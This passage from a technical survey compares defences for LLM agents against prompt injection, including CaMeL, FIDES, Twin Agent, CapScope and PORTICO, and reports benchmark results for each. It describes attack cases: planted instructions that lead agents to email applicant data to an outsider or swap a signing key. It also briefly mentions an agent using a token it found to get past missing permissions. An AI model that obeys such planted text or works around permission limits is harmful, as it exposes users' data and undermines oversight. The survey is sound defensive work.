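The design has a privileged model, a quarantined model and a controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text such as emails or web pages. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. The controller is a harness that also passes material between the models. A request to summarise the latest email goes like this:

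1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller stores the text without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model handles only the names of the variables. An email with instructions to delete everything could spoil the summary but couldn't cause a deletion, because the model that reads it has no tools. Willison allows one exception to the rule against passing text back. The quarantined model may choose from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

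Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The protection also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting malicious text into the request.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a further weakness. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address. Anyone who can edit the notes can make it return a different one, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the address. The assistant still performs the sequence of actions the user wanted, but with data the attacker has changed.

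### CaMeL

The DeepMind paper introduced a system called CaMeL to deal with this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It does this from the user's request, before any tool has run. For the request about Bob, the plan might look like this:

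```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did he want?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It tags every value with its source and the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they are labels on data, not rights that a program holds. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short Python function checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

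Suppose the policy for email lets an attachment go only to people who may already read it, and an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes with another one:

1. The interpreter reads the notes and tags them as coming from a file that other people can edit.
2. The quarantined model extracts the attacker's address and the document's title. Both values inherit the tag, because they come from the notes.
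3. The interpreter fetches the document and tags it with its permitted readers, the user and Bob.
4. The policy compares the recipient with that list. The attacker isn't on it, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

A policy could instead refuse any address from an untrusted source, but Bob's real address comes from the same notes, so this would also block the legitimate task. The reader policy also fails if the attacker changes the title to that of another document Bob may read, because the email then goes out with the wrong attachment. The protection therefore depends on the quality of the policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the risk that users will tire of approval requests.

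Writing the plan first also lets software check all of it before anything happens. CaMeL's own policies apply to one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a model of every path it could take and check that model against rules about order, such as requiring a security team's approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeL alone would detect the missing approval only on reaching that step, after using time and tokens on everything before it. A plan also shows which tools the job can call, so a harness could withhold all the others from the start.

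### Results and costs

CaMeL stops the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark but also fails many of the harmless tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while the competing system completed 59. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found much the same. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL completed 30.9% of tasks and an undefended agent completed 61.9%. Both tests were run by researchers proposing alternatives, who had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL. *Twin Agent* also cut the number of attempts CaMeL gets from ten to three, but it reports that CaMeL completed about 35% in the original paper, so the cut explains only a small part of the gap.

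CaMeL also uses more tokens, the units of text that models read and write. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence.

Stronger models seem to lose less task success when they run under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator delegates industrial tasks to four subagents. Running CaMeL inside every agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

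Those models also gain less from CaMeL on standard attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. Without CaMeL, the benchmark's attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They caution that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model therefore rests on its guarantee that an injection can't add a step to the plan, no matter how an attacker words it.

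### When one agent instructs another

The guarantee covers a single agent and doesn't automatically extend to a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each running its own copy of CaMeL: an orchestrator, a subagent that queries a database and a subagent that sends messages. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing all job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to also send the data to an outside email address.

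The planning models in the orchestrator and the database agent never received the planted text. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its task description for the messaging agent, whose planning model treats the task description as its user's request. That model followed the planted instruction in the summary and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the outside address.

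In the team version of AgentDojo, separate copies of CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still worked had crossed between agents in this way. The solution is to divide each delegation into a written instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter ensures that the instruction doesn't depend on anything a tool returned and that the subagent's planning model can't read the variables. No attack succeeded against this version, and task success on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

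This rule would be awkward for coding agents. In the refactor, an orchestrator might read a billing script and tell a worker that the call in it belongs to the overnight run. If the script counts as untrusted, the orchestrator's planning model couldn't read it. A quarantined model could describe the script, but the description could reach the worker only as a variable that the worker's planner can't see.

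### Plan-then-execute and map-reduce

CaMeL is meant for general use, but a simpler design may be enough for a job with a predictable structure. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six patterns, including the dual-LLM design and plans written as code. In all six, once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern deliberately limits what an agent can do.

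In plan-then-execute, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the schedule to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can change the body of the email, but it can't change the recipient or add a third action. The protection is weaker when the planned tools are flexible. If the plan consists of the Unix commands `find` and `mv`, an injection could still make the agent find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

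Map-reduce sends each piece of untrusted material to a separate model that has no tools and restricts what that model can return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of emailing this month's invoices to the accounts department. A model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice, and another then emails the matching files. An attacker could get a malicious file emailed this way, but a fake invoice would achieve the same thing. The malicious file cannot affect how the other files are handled.

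Part of the refactor could be split this way. A separate model could read the code around each of the 400 calls and answer "customer waiting", "overnight job" or "unsure", and an ordinary script could insert the matching timeout. A malicious comment next to one call could then at most give that call the wrong timeout. The calls marked "unsure" would still need a closer look, and the pattern doesn't help when a test fails for an unexpected reason.

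For a general coding agent, the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider is much more restrictive. A quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. The coding agent receives only this list, without the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on.

### Tracking labels in FIDES

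The CaMeL planner receives no tool results, even harmless ones. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that hides only the results that would make the planner's context less trustworthy.

Each piece of data in FIDES has one label for integrity, trusted or untrusted, and another for confidentiality, the set of people who may read it. When the system combines two pieces, the result keeps the restrictions of both. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

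The planner's context has labels too. In an ordinary agent with this kind of tracking, one untrusted email in the context makes every later decision untrusted, and the policy then blocks actions such as sending a message. FIDES avoids this by hiding a result in a variable if adding it would lower the trust of the context. Otherwise, the planner sees the result as usual. The planner can also query an isolated model about a hidden variable and restrict the form of the answer. A policy may let the planner read a yes or no, because a single bit is too small to contain an instruction.

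Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without the restricted answers. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an undefended agent and never against FIDES. Averaged across the benchmark's four settings, the undefended agent completed 84% of the harmless tasks. Adding labels and policy checks reduced this to 42%. FIDES, which also hides results selectively, completed 50%, recovering about 8 of the 42 percentage points lost.

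The labels track data that moves from one place to another, but an attacker who can watch which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secrets that guided its choices.

### Planning before reading

Much of the lost work has a common cause, which is that the planner must choose its actions before it knows what the material contains. Costa and colleagues define precisely which tasks allow this. Let D be the set of states the data might be in, and let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that solve task t when the data is in state d. The task is data independent if

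⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

A task qualifies if at least one sequence of tool calls, ending in the same final answer, works whatever the data contains. Sending the three latest emails to a colleague qualifies, because the agent can pass their text along in a variable, but creating a calendar event only if one of the emails contains a meeting request does not. The researchers classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, and about 43% of its Slack and banking tasks, as depending on the data in this way. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES usually blocks these, as intended.

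A plan written as a program is more flexible than a fixed sequence because it can contain branches and loops. Untrusted data can determine which branch runs, but it can't add a new one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that the tasks this approach still can't handle are those where the untrusted data itself specifies the necessary actions, and describes this as a fundamental limitation of the separation.

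Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures in their tests came from committing to a plan too early. CaMeL couldn't add a step when a result showed that one was necessary, as an ordinary agent could. Sometimes a subagent had no data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, which the orchestrator's program then processed as if the dates matched. The researchers also had to document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner writes code to process results it has never seen.

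The obstacle in this refactor is what the agent discovers along the way, not the number of calls, since a loop can handle 400 as easily as four. Suppose the tests in one package fail because a helper function calls `fetch_record` on behalf of other code and has no timeout to pass on. An ordinary agent would read the error, open the helper, add a timeout to it and update its callers. A planner that has never read the repository can't include these steps in its plan because it has no information about the helper. The plan could let the quarantined model decide what to do after a failure, but an attacker who controlled that model would then have the influence that the separation is meant to prevent.

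### Passing back more information

Several designs let a little information return to the acting model. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allow numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from fixed lists, none of which can express an instruction. They built an agent that fixes bugs without reading the bug report, which on a public project may come from a stranger:

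1. A quarantined agent reads the report and investigates the code. It returns a bug category, the likely scale of the fix and a list of suspicious places, each given as a file number and a range of lines.
2. A planning agent that has not seen the report examines a clean copy of the code and writes three possible plans.
3. A quarantined judge that has seen the report returns the number of the best plan.
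4. The privileged agent carries out that plan on another clean copy.

Jacob and colleagues tested this separation on 180 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. They added an instruction to each report to create an unrelated file, and the agent never obeyed it. An attacker could still send the agent to the wrong lines by giving misleading information, but they don't aim to stop that kind of attack. File numbers and line ranges describe the location of a bug well, but other kinds of tasks would need a different format.

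Hu and colleagues propose Twin Agent, in which the model that reads can send the model that acts only short hints in ordinary language. The Explore Agent reads the untrusted text, and only the Safe Agent, which never sees that text, can carry out privileged actions. Before each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 characters in the coding test, or 200 in AgentDojo. The hint only has to supply what is missing for the next step, because the Explore Agent can see everything the Safe Agent has done so far. The design suits work in which each result changes what to do next, since nobody has to write the plan in advance.

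The security argument is that successful attacks on recent models tend to be long, so a short hint leaves little room for one. A separate model also checks each hint for signs of an attack, and the Safe Agent has instructions to treat hints as background information.

| Benchmark and model | Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
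| | Strict separation, no hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

The coding test used 232 bug reports with planted instructions to write a secret code to a file or delete a file. The agent with no hints, which had no information about the bug it had to fix, failed every task. On AgentDojo, Twin Agent did better than the undefended agent in three settings but worse on Slack tasks, where completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. The coding agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended one.

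Twin Agent's design depends on attacks being long, so fixed attacks are a weak test of it. Hu and colleagues therefore also tried an attack made for Twin Agent. They used a model to search for short malicious hints, then planted text in the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to copy those hints word for word. The Explore Agent always complied, and the Safe Agent carried out the malicious action in 11 of the 232 tasks (4.7%). When the researchers ran those 11 tasks five more times each, the attack never worked, so its success seems to be partly chance. But an attacker who can file many bug reports can keep trying. The researchers didn't test attacks that develop over several steps, because of the cost, and they state that Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee.

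The length limit is adjustable. In a smaller trial, longer hints raised both task completion and the risk of attack. CaMeL has no such setting because its planner receives no untrusted text.

Both coding experiments treated only the bug report as untrusted, so the Safe Agent read the repository and the output of its own commands directly. In the refactor, the request comes from the company's own developers, and a planted instruction would more likely be in the code, perhaps in a comment copied from an outside project. The Safe Agent would read that comment along with the rest of the file. Hiding the comment would require treating the code as untrusted too, and the Safe Agent would then be editing 120 files it couldn't read, guided by 100-character hints. Neither experiment tested a setup like that, and each of their tasks was a single bug report rather than a change across 30 packages.

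## Giving each subagent its own permissions

A harness can let each agent read what its work requires, including any code it has to edit, and limit what the agent can do if it then follows a planted instruction. How well this works in a team depends on whether the agents share one set of permissions or each have their own.

### Why a shared policy is too broad

Suppose a job has n steps, a different agent carries out each one, and step i requires the set of privileges Pᵢ. If one policy covers the whole team, it must allow

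P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

or the job can't finish. Every agent then holds the privileges that all the other steps require, however carefully somebody wrote the policy. Removing a privilege because one agent might misuse it would stop another agent from doing its work.

In the refactor, giving all the workers the same permissions would cancel the benefit of dividing the edits. If each of the 120 workers could write to all 120 files during its single step, their total exposure would rise from 120 file-steps to 14,400, the same as for one agent with write access to every file for all 120 steps.

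Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, give an example with a smaller team. A developer asks for a fix to some failing login tests. The orchestrator tells one subagent, the runner, to run the tests, and another, the patcher, to edit the source code. An attacker has altered a test file so that the test output includes an official-looking notice to replace a signing key in the source code. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge logins.

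The runner sees the notice because reading test output is its job. It doesn't need to edit source code, but it can because it shares a policy with the patcher, which does need to. A list of forbidden files and commands wouldn't help, since the key is in an ordinary source file and an ordinary edit can change it.

### How CapScope works

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, an addition to the harness that keeps a separate set of permissions for each agent. It works in three stages:

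1. Before any agent reads the repository, a model receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, without their contents. It predicts which permissions the whole task will need. The harness checks this prediction and fixes it as a ceiling for the session.
2. When the orchestrator delegates a subtask, it proposes permissions for the subagent. The harness keeps the proposed permissions that lie within the ceiling and drops the others.
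3. Whenever an agent calls a tool, the harness looks up that agent's permissions and refuses the call if none of them covers it.

The harness stores the permissions outside every model's context. A planted instruction can make an agent request a forbidden action, but it can't raise the limit on those permissions, because the harness set that limit before any agent could read the instruction.

Formally, a permission is a pair (e, φ), where e is an effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test that the call's arguments must pass, such as naming a file in a certain folder. One permission is no broader than another, written c′ ⪯ c, if both have the same effect and every argument that passes the test in c′ also passes the test in c. If D is the ceiling and C is the set of proposed permissions, the subagent receives

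{c′ ∈ C : c′ ⪯ c for some c ∈ D}

Permission to edit a whole source folder can be narrowed to one file in it, but never the reverse. For commands, the harness checks that the program and its arguments begin with an entry on an allowed list. It splits a compound command and checks every part, so permission to run the tests doesn't cover a second command chained after them.

In the login example, the runner can read the test files and run the tests, but only the patcher can write source code. When the runner tries to replace the signing key, the harness blocks the attempt.

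The orchestrator is a partial exception to attenuation. It can have read-only access and still give the patcher write access, because the ceiling, not its own permissions, limits what it can grant. It therefore has some authority to change the source code through the patcher, without the privilege to edit it directly. If the runner repeats the notice in its report, the orchestrator might accept it as true and pass the request to the patcher.

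CapScope also has gaps that only a sandbox can close. It doesn't check what the project's own code does during a test run. It limits which files the file-reading tool can open, but the harness also lets agents run commands such as `grep` and `find`, which can search files outside those limits. For this reason, Bouras and colleagues don't present CapScope as a way to keep secrets.

### What separate permissions prevented

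To test CapScope, Bouras and colleagues used five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing set of tests. They planted an instruction to run one of the project's own utilities or write to one of its files. Other maintenance work could legitimately involve these actions, but none of the repairs required them. Each action left a marker on the disk, so the researchers could check whether it had happened without relying on the agents' reports.

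They put the instruction in five places: the project's README, a file of standing instructions for agents, a reusable prompt file called a skill, a comment in the source code, and the test output. They ran every combination of project, place and permission scheme three times, for a total of 300 runs. Every run used the same team of agents, all running Qwen3.5-Flash: an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher, and a verifier that reran the tests after each fix.

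| Permission scheme | Injected action took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission checks | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden files and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One shared policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference, because the injected actions were ordinary operations inside the project. The shared policy stopped some attacks by removing permissions that no step required. It had to keep permissions that one agent needed and another might misuse, and attacks still succeeded in 33 runs. Since the same four agents did the work under every scheme, the drop from 33 to 3 can't come from dividing the job. The drop is good evidence for separate permissions, although 75 runs on five bugs are less informative than 75 different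 tasks.

Under CapScope, the model still attempted the injected action in 34 runs, and the harness allowed it in three of them. CapScope didn't make the model more resistant to the planted instructions. It would have fewer attacks to stop with a model that follows fewer of these instructions, as GPT-5.5 did in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

All three successful attacks came through the file of standing instructions, which the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can still succeed. A subagent may receive more permission than its subtask requires, such as write access to a folder when it only has to change one file. Planted text can also influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask, so that the subagent receives the permission the attacker wants. The ceiling applies in both cases, but actions it allows can still do harm.

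The seven failed repairs had several causes:

- In two runs, the predicted ceiling left out permission to edit the source code, so the patcher couldn't make the fix.
- In two others, the runner proposed the correct edit but had no permission to make it, and the orchestrator never passed the edit to the patcher.
- In the last three, the repaired code passed its tests, but the session had reached its time limit of 900 seconds.

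Bouras and colleagues attribute only the first two to a ceiling that was too restrictive. The next two arguably also resulted from separate permissions, because the runner could have made the edit itself under a shared policy. But the team completed the same number of repairs under the shared policy, and the difference of four runs from the unrestricted team is small enough to be due to chance.

The extra time is a clearer drawback. The mean run time more than doubled, from 145 to 316 seconds. Five runs that reached the time limit pulled the mean up, and the median under CapScope was 208 seconds. Part of the delay came from agents that kept trying after a refusal. Of the 34 runs in which the model attempted the injected action, 27 included repeated attempts. Choosing grants and starting subagents may also have added time, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes. In ordinary use,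 a developer could end the retries by rejecting the first attempt, but the test ran without a person present.

Bouras and colleagues caution that five small repairs with one model don't represent large refactors, dependency migrations or long-running work, where missing permissions and approval requests may be more common. In the change to `fetch_record`, for example, 120 files call the function, but the file names don't show which ones. A ceiling based on names alone would have to cover most of the source code or risk leaving out files that need edits.

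### Permissions that expire

A CapScope subagent keeps its permissions until it finishes. This matters little for one short edit, but in a longer subtask the subagent may need a file only briefly and still keep access to it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor between a coding agent and its tools that withdraws temporary permissions during a task.

PORTICO follows a contract that somebody writes before the task begins. The contract lists the agent's initial permissions, the additional ones it may request, the events that end each additional grant, and the actions that PORTICO must always refuse. A temporary permission has a cycle of four stages:

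- **Request.** The agent asks for one of the additional permissions in the contract.
- **Grant.** If the contract allows it at that point, PORTICO issues a handle, a reference to one resource and one kind of effect. The agent can use it from its next step.
- **Use.** The agent reads or edits the file through the handle. Knowing the file's name is not enough.
- **Closure.** When one of the listed events occurs, PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the options that the agent sees.

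Santos-Grueiro's main example resembles the refactor. An agent has to extend an optional timeout from a project's interface code to its serialization code, which converts data into a form that programs can store or send. The task runs as follows:

1. The agent starts with permission to read and edit the interface file and its test file, and to run the related tests.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids it.
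3. It requests access to the serialization file. The contract lists this file as a possible addition, so PORTICO issues handles for reading and writing it.
4. The agent reads and edits the file.
5. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handles. The agent is back to its initial permissions.
6. The agent tries to use an old handle, and PORTICO refuses.

The agent can't prolong a grant by claiming that it still needs the file. PORTICO accepts only trusted events, such as the result of a test run that it started itself, a signal from the workflow software that a stage is complete, or a decision by an authenticated person. Once a grant has closed, a new one also requires a new trusted event. Closing a grant can prevent later edits, but anything the agent has already read, including secrets, stays in its context.

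### The benefit and cost of expiry

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never cancelled them. In ten runs with each version, the agent completed the task and later tried to reread a file it no longer needed. PORTICO blocked all ten attempts, and the other version allowed all ten.

A scripted test of six forbidden writes gave the same result, with none carried out under PORTICO and all six carried out under the other version. The result was the same again in six cases where a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, received a planted instruction to reuse an expired permission. These cases covered file edits, changes to a repository's history or settings, and network connections.

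Those results follow almost directly from the design, since a cancelled handle fails and an uncancelled one still works. They show that the monitor works as intended, but they don't measure how often an agent in normal use would misuse a permission it no longer needed.

On 37 coding tasks with five runs each, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools. All of the PORTICO runs stayed within their contracts, while about 8% of the fixed-list runs did not. A version of PORTICO that could never add to the initial permissions completed only 21% of runs, so agents needed to be able to request more permissions for most of these tasks.

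In tests on real Python libraries, agents completed all 14 tasks in the main set whether or not grants expired. In a supplementary set of 42 combinations of contract and model setup, they completed 31 under PORTICO and all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Some contracts closed a grant too early or provided no way to reopen it, and some agents didn't ask for a new one. The same problem could occur in the refactor if write access to a package ended as soon as its tests passed, and work on another package then revealed a missed call in the first.

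PORTICO also depends heavily on the contract. The main safety tests used the same contract to restrict the agent and to judge whether it had broken the rules, so they can't show whether the contract was sensible. In separate checks on the timeout task, removing the rule for the serialization file blocked legitimate work, and adding a mistaken rule for the packaging notes led to the expected violation.

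Eight templates were enough for the 70 test cases, which suggests that people wouldn't have to write every contract from scratch. But Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or review, or whether two people would write the same one. The timeout example works because somebody knew beforehand that the serialization file might need a change. In the refactor, whoever writes the contract might not know about a helper function that other code uses to call `fetch_record`.

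### Passing narrower permissions between services

CapScope and PORTICO each keep the permissions in one place and check every tool call there. When a subagent runs on another company's service, the request has to include the subagent's permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes narrowing permissions (attenuation) whenever an agent passes on part of its task. For high-stakes work, access would last only as long as the task. If an agent began to behave suspiciously, the system would cancel its permissions and those of every agent further down the chain. The paper presents this as a framework for future systems and doesn't test it.

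Common authorisation standards only partly support giving each subagent its own permissions. OAuth is a standard that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that an extension of OAuth can record a chain of agents acting for one another, but that the standard doesn't work out a narrower permission at each link. The record could help someone investigate an incident afterwards, but it doesn't limit what the last agent in the chain can do.

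Macaroons, an older kind of access token, do allow narrowing. Any holder can add a restriction to a macaroon before passing it on, and no later holder can remove it. The service that issues the token has a secret key k and computes a signature s₀ from the key and the token's identifier. Each added restriction rᵢ produces a new signature from the previous one:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

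HMAC combines a key with a piece of text to produce a short code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. An orchestrator passes on only the latest signature. The subagent can use it to add another restriction, but can't recover the earlier signature it would need to remove one. The issuing service knows k, so it can recompute the whole chain and check the result.

Surapani and colleagues list restrictions that an orchestrator could add for a subagent, including a particular task, a time limit, a maximum number of uses and a permitted recipient. They point out that a restriction helps only if the service that checks the token can interpret it.

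The time these checks take can be negligible compared with a model's response time. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a technical report on a system called cA2A, which took about 0.22 milliseconds per link to verify 5,400 generated chains of delegation.

Attenuation still doesn't guarantee least privilege. An orchestrator that passes on all its permissions hasn't exceeded them, so a check that only rejects wider grants will accept the delegation, and something else has to choose a narrower one. *CAPMAS* (2026), which describes a system that uses macaroons to pass permissions between agents, makes the related point that these tokens can't determine which privileges a request warrants.

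### Subagent permissions in current products

Current coding agents let developers restrict individual subagents, mostly by whole tools or broad modes. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a Codex subagent starts with its parent's sandbox policy. A developer can define a read-only subagent, and OpenAI's sample setup for reviewing code uses three. But Codex reapplies any permission changes the user made during the session, even if the subagent's own configuration file sets something different. If a subagent needs a new approval and no user is available to give it, the action fails and Codex reports the error to the parent.

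Claude Code offers finer control, with several exceptions that are easy to miss. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains how to list the tools that a subagent may or may not use. These lists apply to whole tools, so an entry that appears to forbid only `git push` removes the entire shell tool. To block just that command, the developer has to add a rule for the whole session, which applies to every agent in it.

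A subagent can also have its own permission mode, which determines what it can do without asking the user. Claude Code ignores this setting if the main conversation is in auto mode, now the default, or in either of two other modes that reduce prompts. If a background subagent asks for permission and the user allows the action for the rest of the session, the approval also covers the main conversation and widens the policy that all the agents share.

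Claude Code can give a subagent a separate working copy of the repository, called a worktree. This keeps the subagent's edits apart from the main copy but doesn't limit which files it can edit in its own copy.

The closest match to CapScope's check on every call is a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before a subagent uses a tool. In the refactor, a developer could write one that rejects any edit outside the file assigned to the worker. The developer would also have to remove the worker's shell tool or make the script check shell commands.

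A hook can also fail without stopping the subagent. On macOS and Linux, a hook script that lacks permission to run blocks nothing. If the subagent's definition is in the project folder, its hooks work only after the user marks that folder as trusted. Anthropic warns that until then, Claude Code runs the subagent without its hooks and records the error in a debug log.

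## Deciding what each subtask needs

A harness that checks every call can only enforce the grant it receives. If the grant is too wide, the harness lets harmful actions through. If the grant is too narrow, the harness blocks the work, as happened in two of the CapScope repairs. A person or program has to choose the grant, usually before it is clear what the work requires.

### Over-granting and under-granting

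Let P be the set of privileges that a subtask requires and G the set that the subagent receives. Over-granting means that G includes something outside P, and under-granting means that P includes something outside G. Two standard measures describe the errors:

precision = |G ∩ P| / |G|

recall = |G ∩ P| / |P|

Suppose a worker in the refactor has to edit four files in the billing package, and the orchestrator gives it write access to ten files, including three of those four. Precision is 30% and recall is 75%. The worker can't finish without access to the fourth file, and it can damage seven files unrelated to its subtask.

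Giving a subtask too little access causes trouble at once, because the subtask fails or the agent stops to ask for more. Too much access does no harm until an agent makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction, so a team may not notice it for months. Teams therefore get constant complaints about narrow permissions and almost none about wide ones, which helps explain why permissions tend to grow.

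Giving a subtask too few permissions gives an attacker nothing extra to use, but it isn't always safe. An agent that lacks a permission it needs may look for another way to finish the task, as the agent at PocketOS did when it used a token it had found.

### How well models choose grants

The orchestrator is an obvious candidate for choosing grants, since it writes the task descriptions. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 12 models do this. The benchmark has 41 scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and engineering, with 258 rounds of questions in total. The orchestrator can read only text and open only part of the workspace, so it has to delegate. It chooses a model, a set of tools, and a list of files and folders for each subagent. Every workspace has at least eight top-level folders, and some are decoys that no subagent needs.

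The subagents run on the same two Gemma 4 models whichever model is the orchestrator, so differences in the scores come from the orchestrator. Ordinary programs check the answers, rather than a model.

Workspace precision is the share of the files available to a subagent that it opened, and tool precision is the share of its tools that it used. The benchmark also checks whether read-only subagents received any tool that can change files, and whether subagents chosen to handle images or sound read any such files. It averages these four measures and multiplies the average by the share of tasks completed.

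| Orchestrator | Tasks completed | Tool precision | Workspace precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 79.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 73.9% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8% | 69.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.5% | 76.4% | 36.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 34.5% | 22.4% | 11.7% |

No model reached 50% workspace precision, so even the best orchestrator gave its subagents about twice as many files as they opened. The models did much better on clear-cut choices. Eleven of the 12 scored at least 92% on withholding file-changing tools from read-only subagents.

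The combined score partly hides the weakness because workspace precision makes up only a quarter of the average. Fable 5 scored 60.0% overall, and doubling its workspace precision would raise that to only about 69%.

Xiong and colleagues report that over-granting did not improve task completion. The table fits that claim, since Fable 5 had both the highest precision and the highest completion rate. But the table compares different models, each run once, and a stronger model may be better at both. A firmer test would widen one model's grants and keep everything else the same. Fable 5's result also includes work by Claude Opus 4.8, which stepped in 124 times when Fable 5 declined requests.

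### Files used and files needed

A perfect score for workspace precision is probably the wrong target. The metric counts the files a subagent used, which may not be the files it needed. A subagent that opens every file in its grant scores 100%, even if it needed only one. In the refactor, a worker might have to find out whether a call belongs to an overnight run, and the answer could be in the billing script or in the scheduler's settings. If it receives both files and finds the answer in the first one it opens, its precision is 50%, though nobody could have known beforehand which file to leave out.

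The measure also ignores recall, so a missing file affects the score only if the task then fails. The harness did count attempts to open something outside the grant, and these varied widely among orchestrators with similar precision. Subagents averaged 0.48 such attempts under GPT-5.5 and 5.78 under DeepSeek V4 Pro. The count doesn't distinguish attempts to open needed files from aimless ones, and it may include both.

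A better measure needs an independent record of what each task requires. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) provides one in AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic terminal tasks, each with permission labels that people reviewed. A model receives the instruction and the terminal environment, then writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write and execute. Programs then test whether the task can succeed under that policy and whether an attack succeeds.

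Frontier models often wrote policies that left out permissions the task needed while granting unused or sensitive ones. Telling a model to be stricter would reduce the excess permissions but lead to more omissions. The omitted permissions tend to be for steps that a command triggers. For example, running the code generator in the refactor might require reading a template not named in the instruction.

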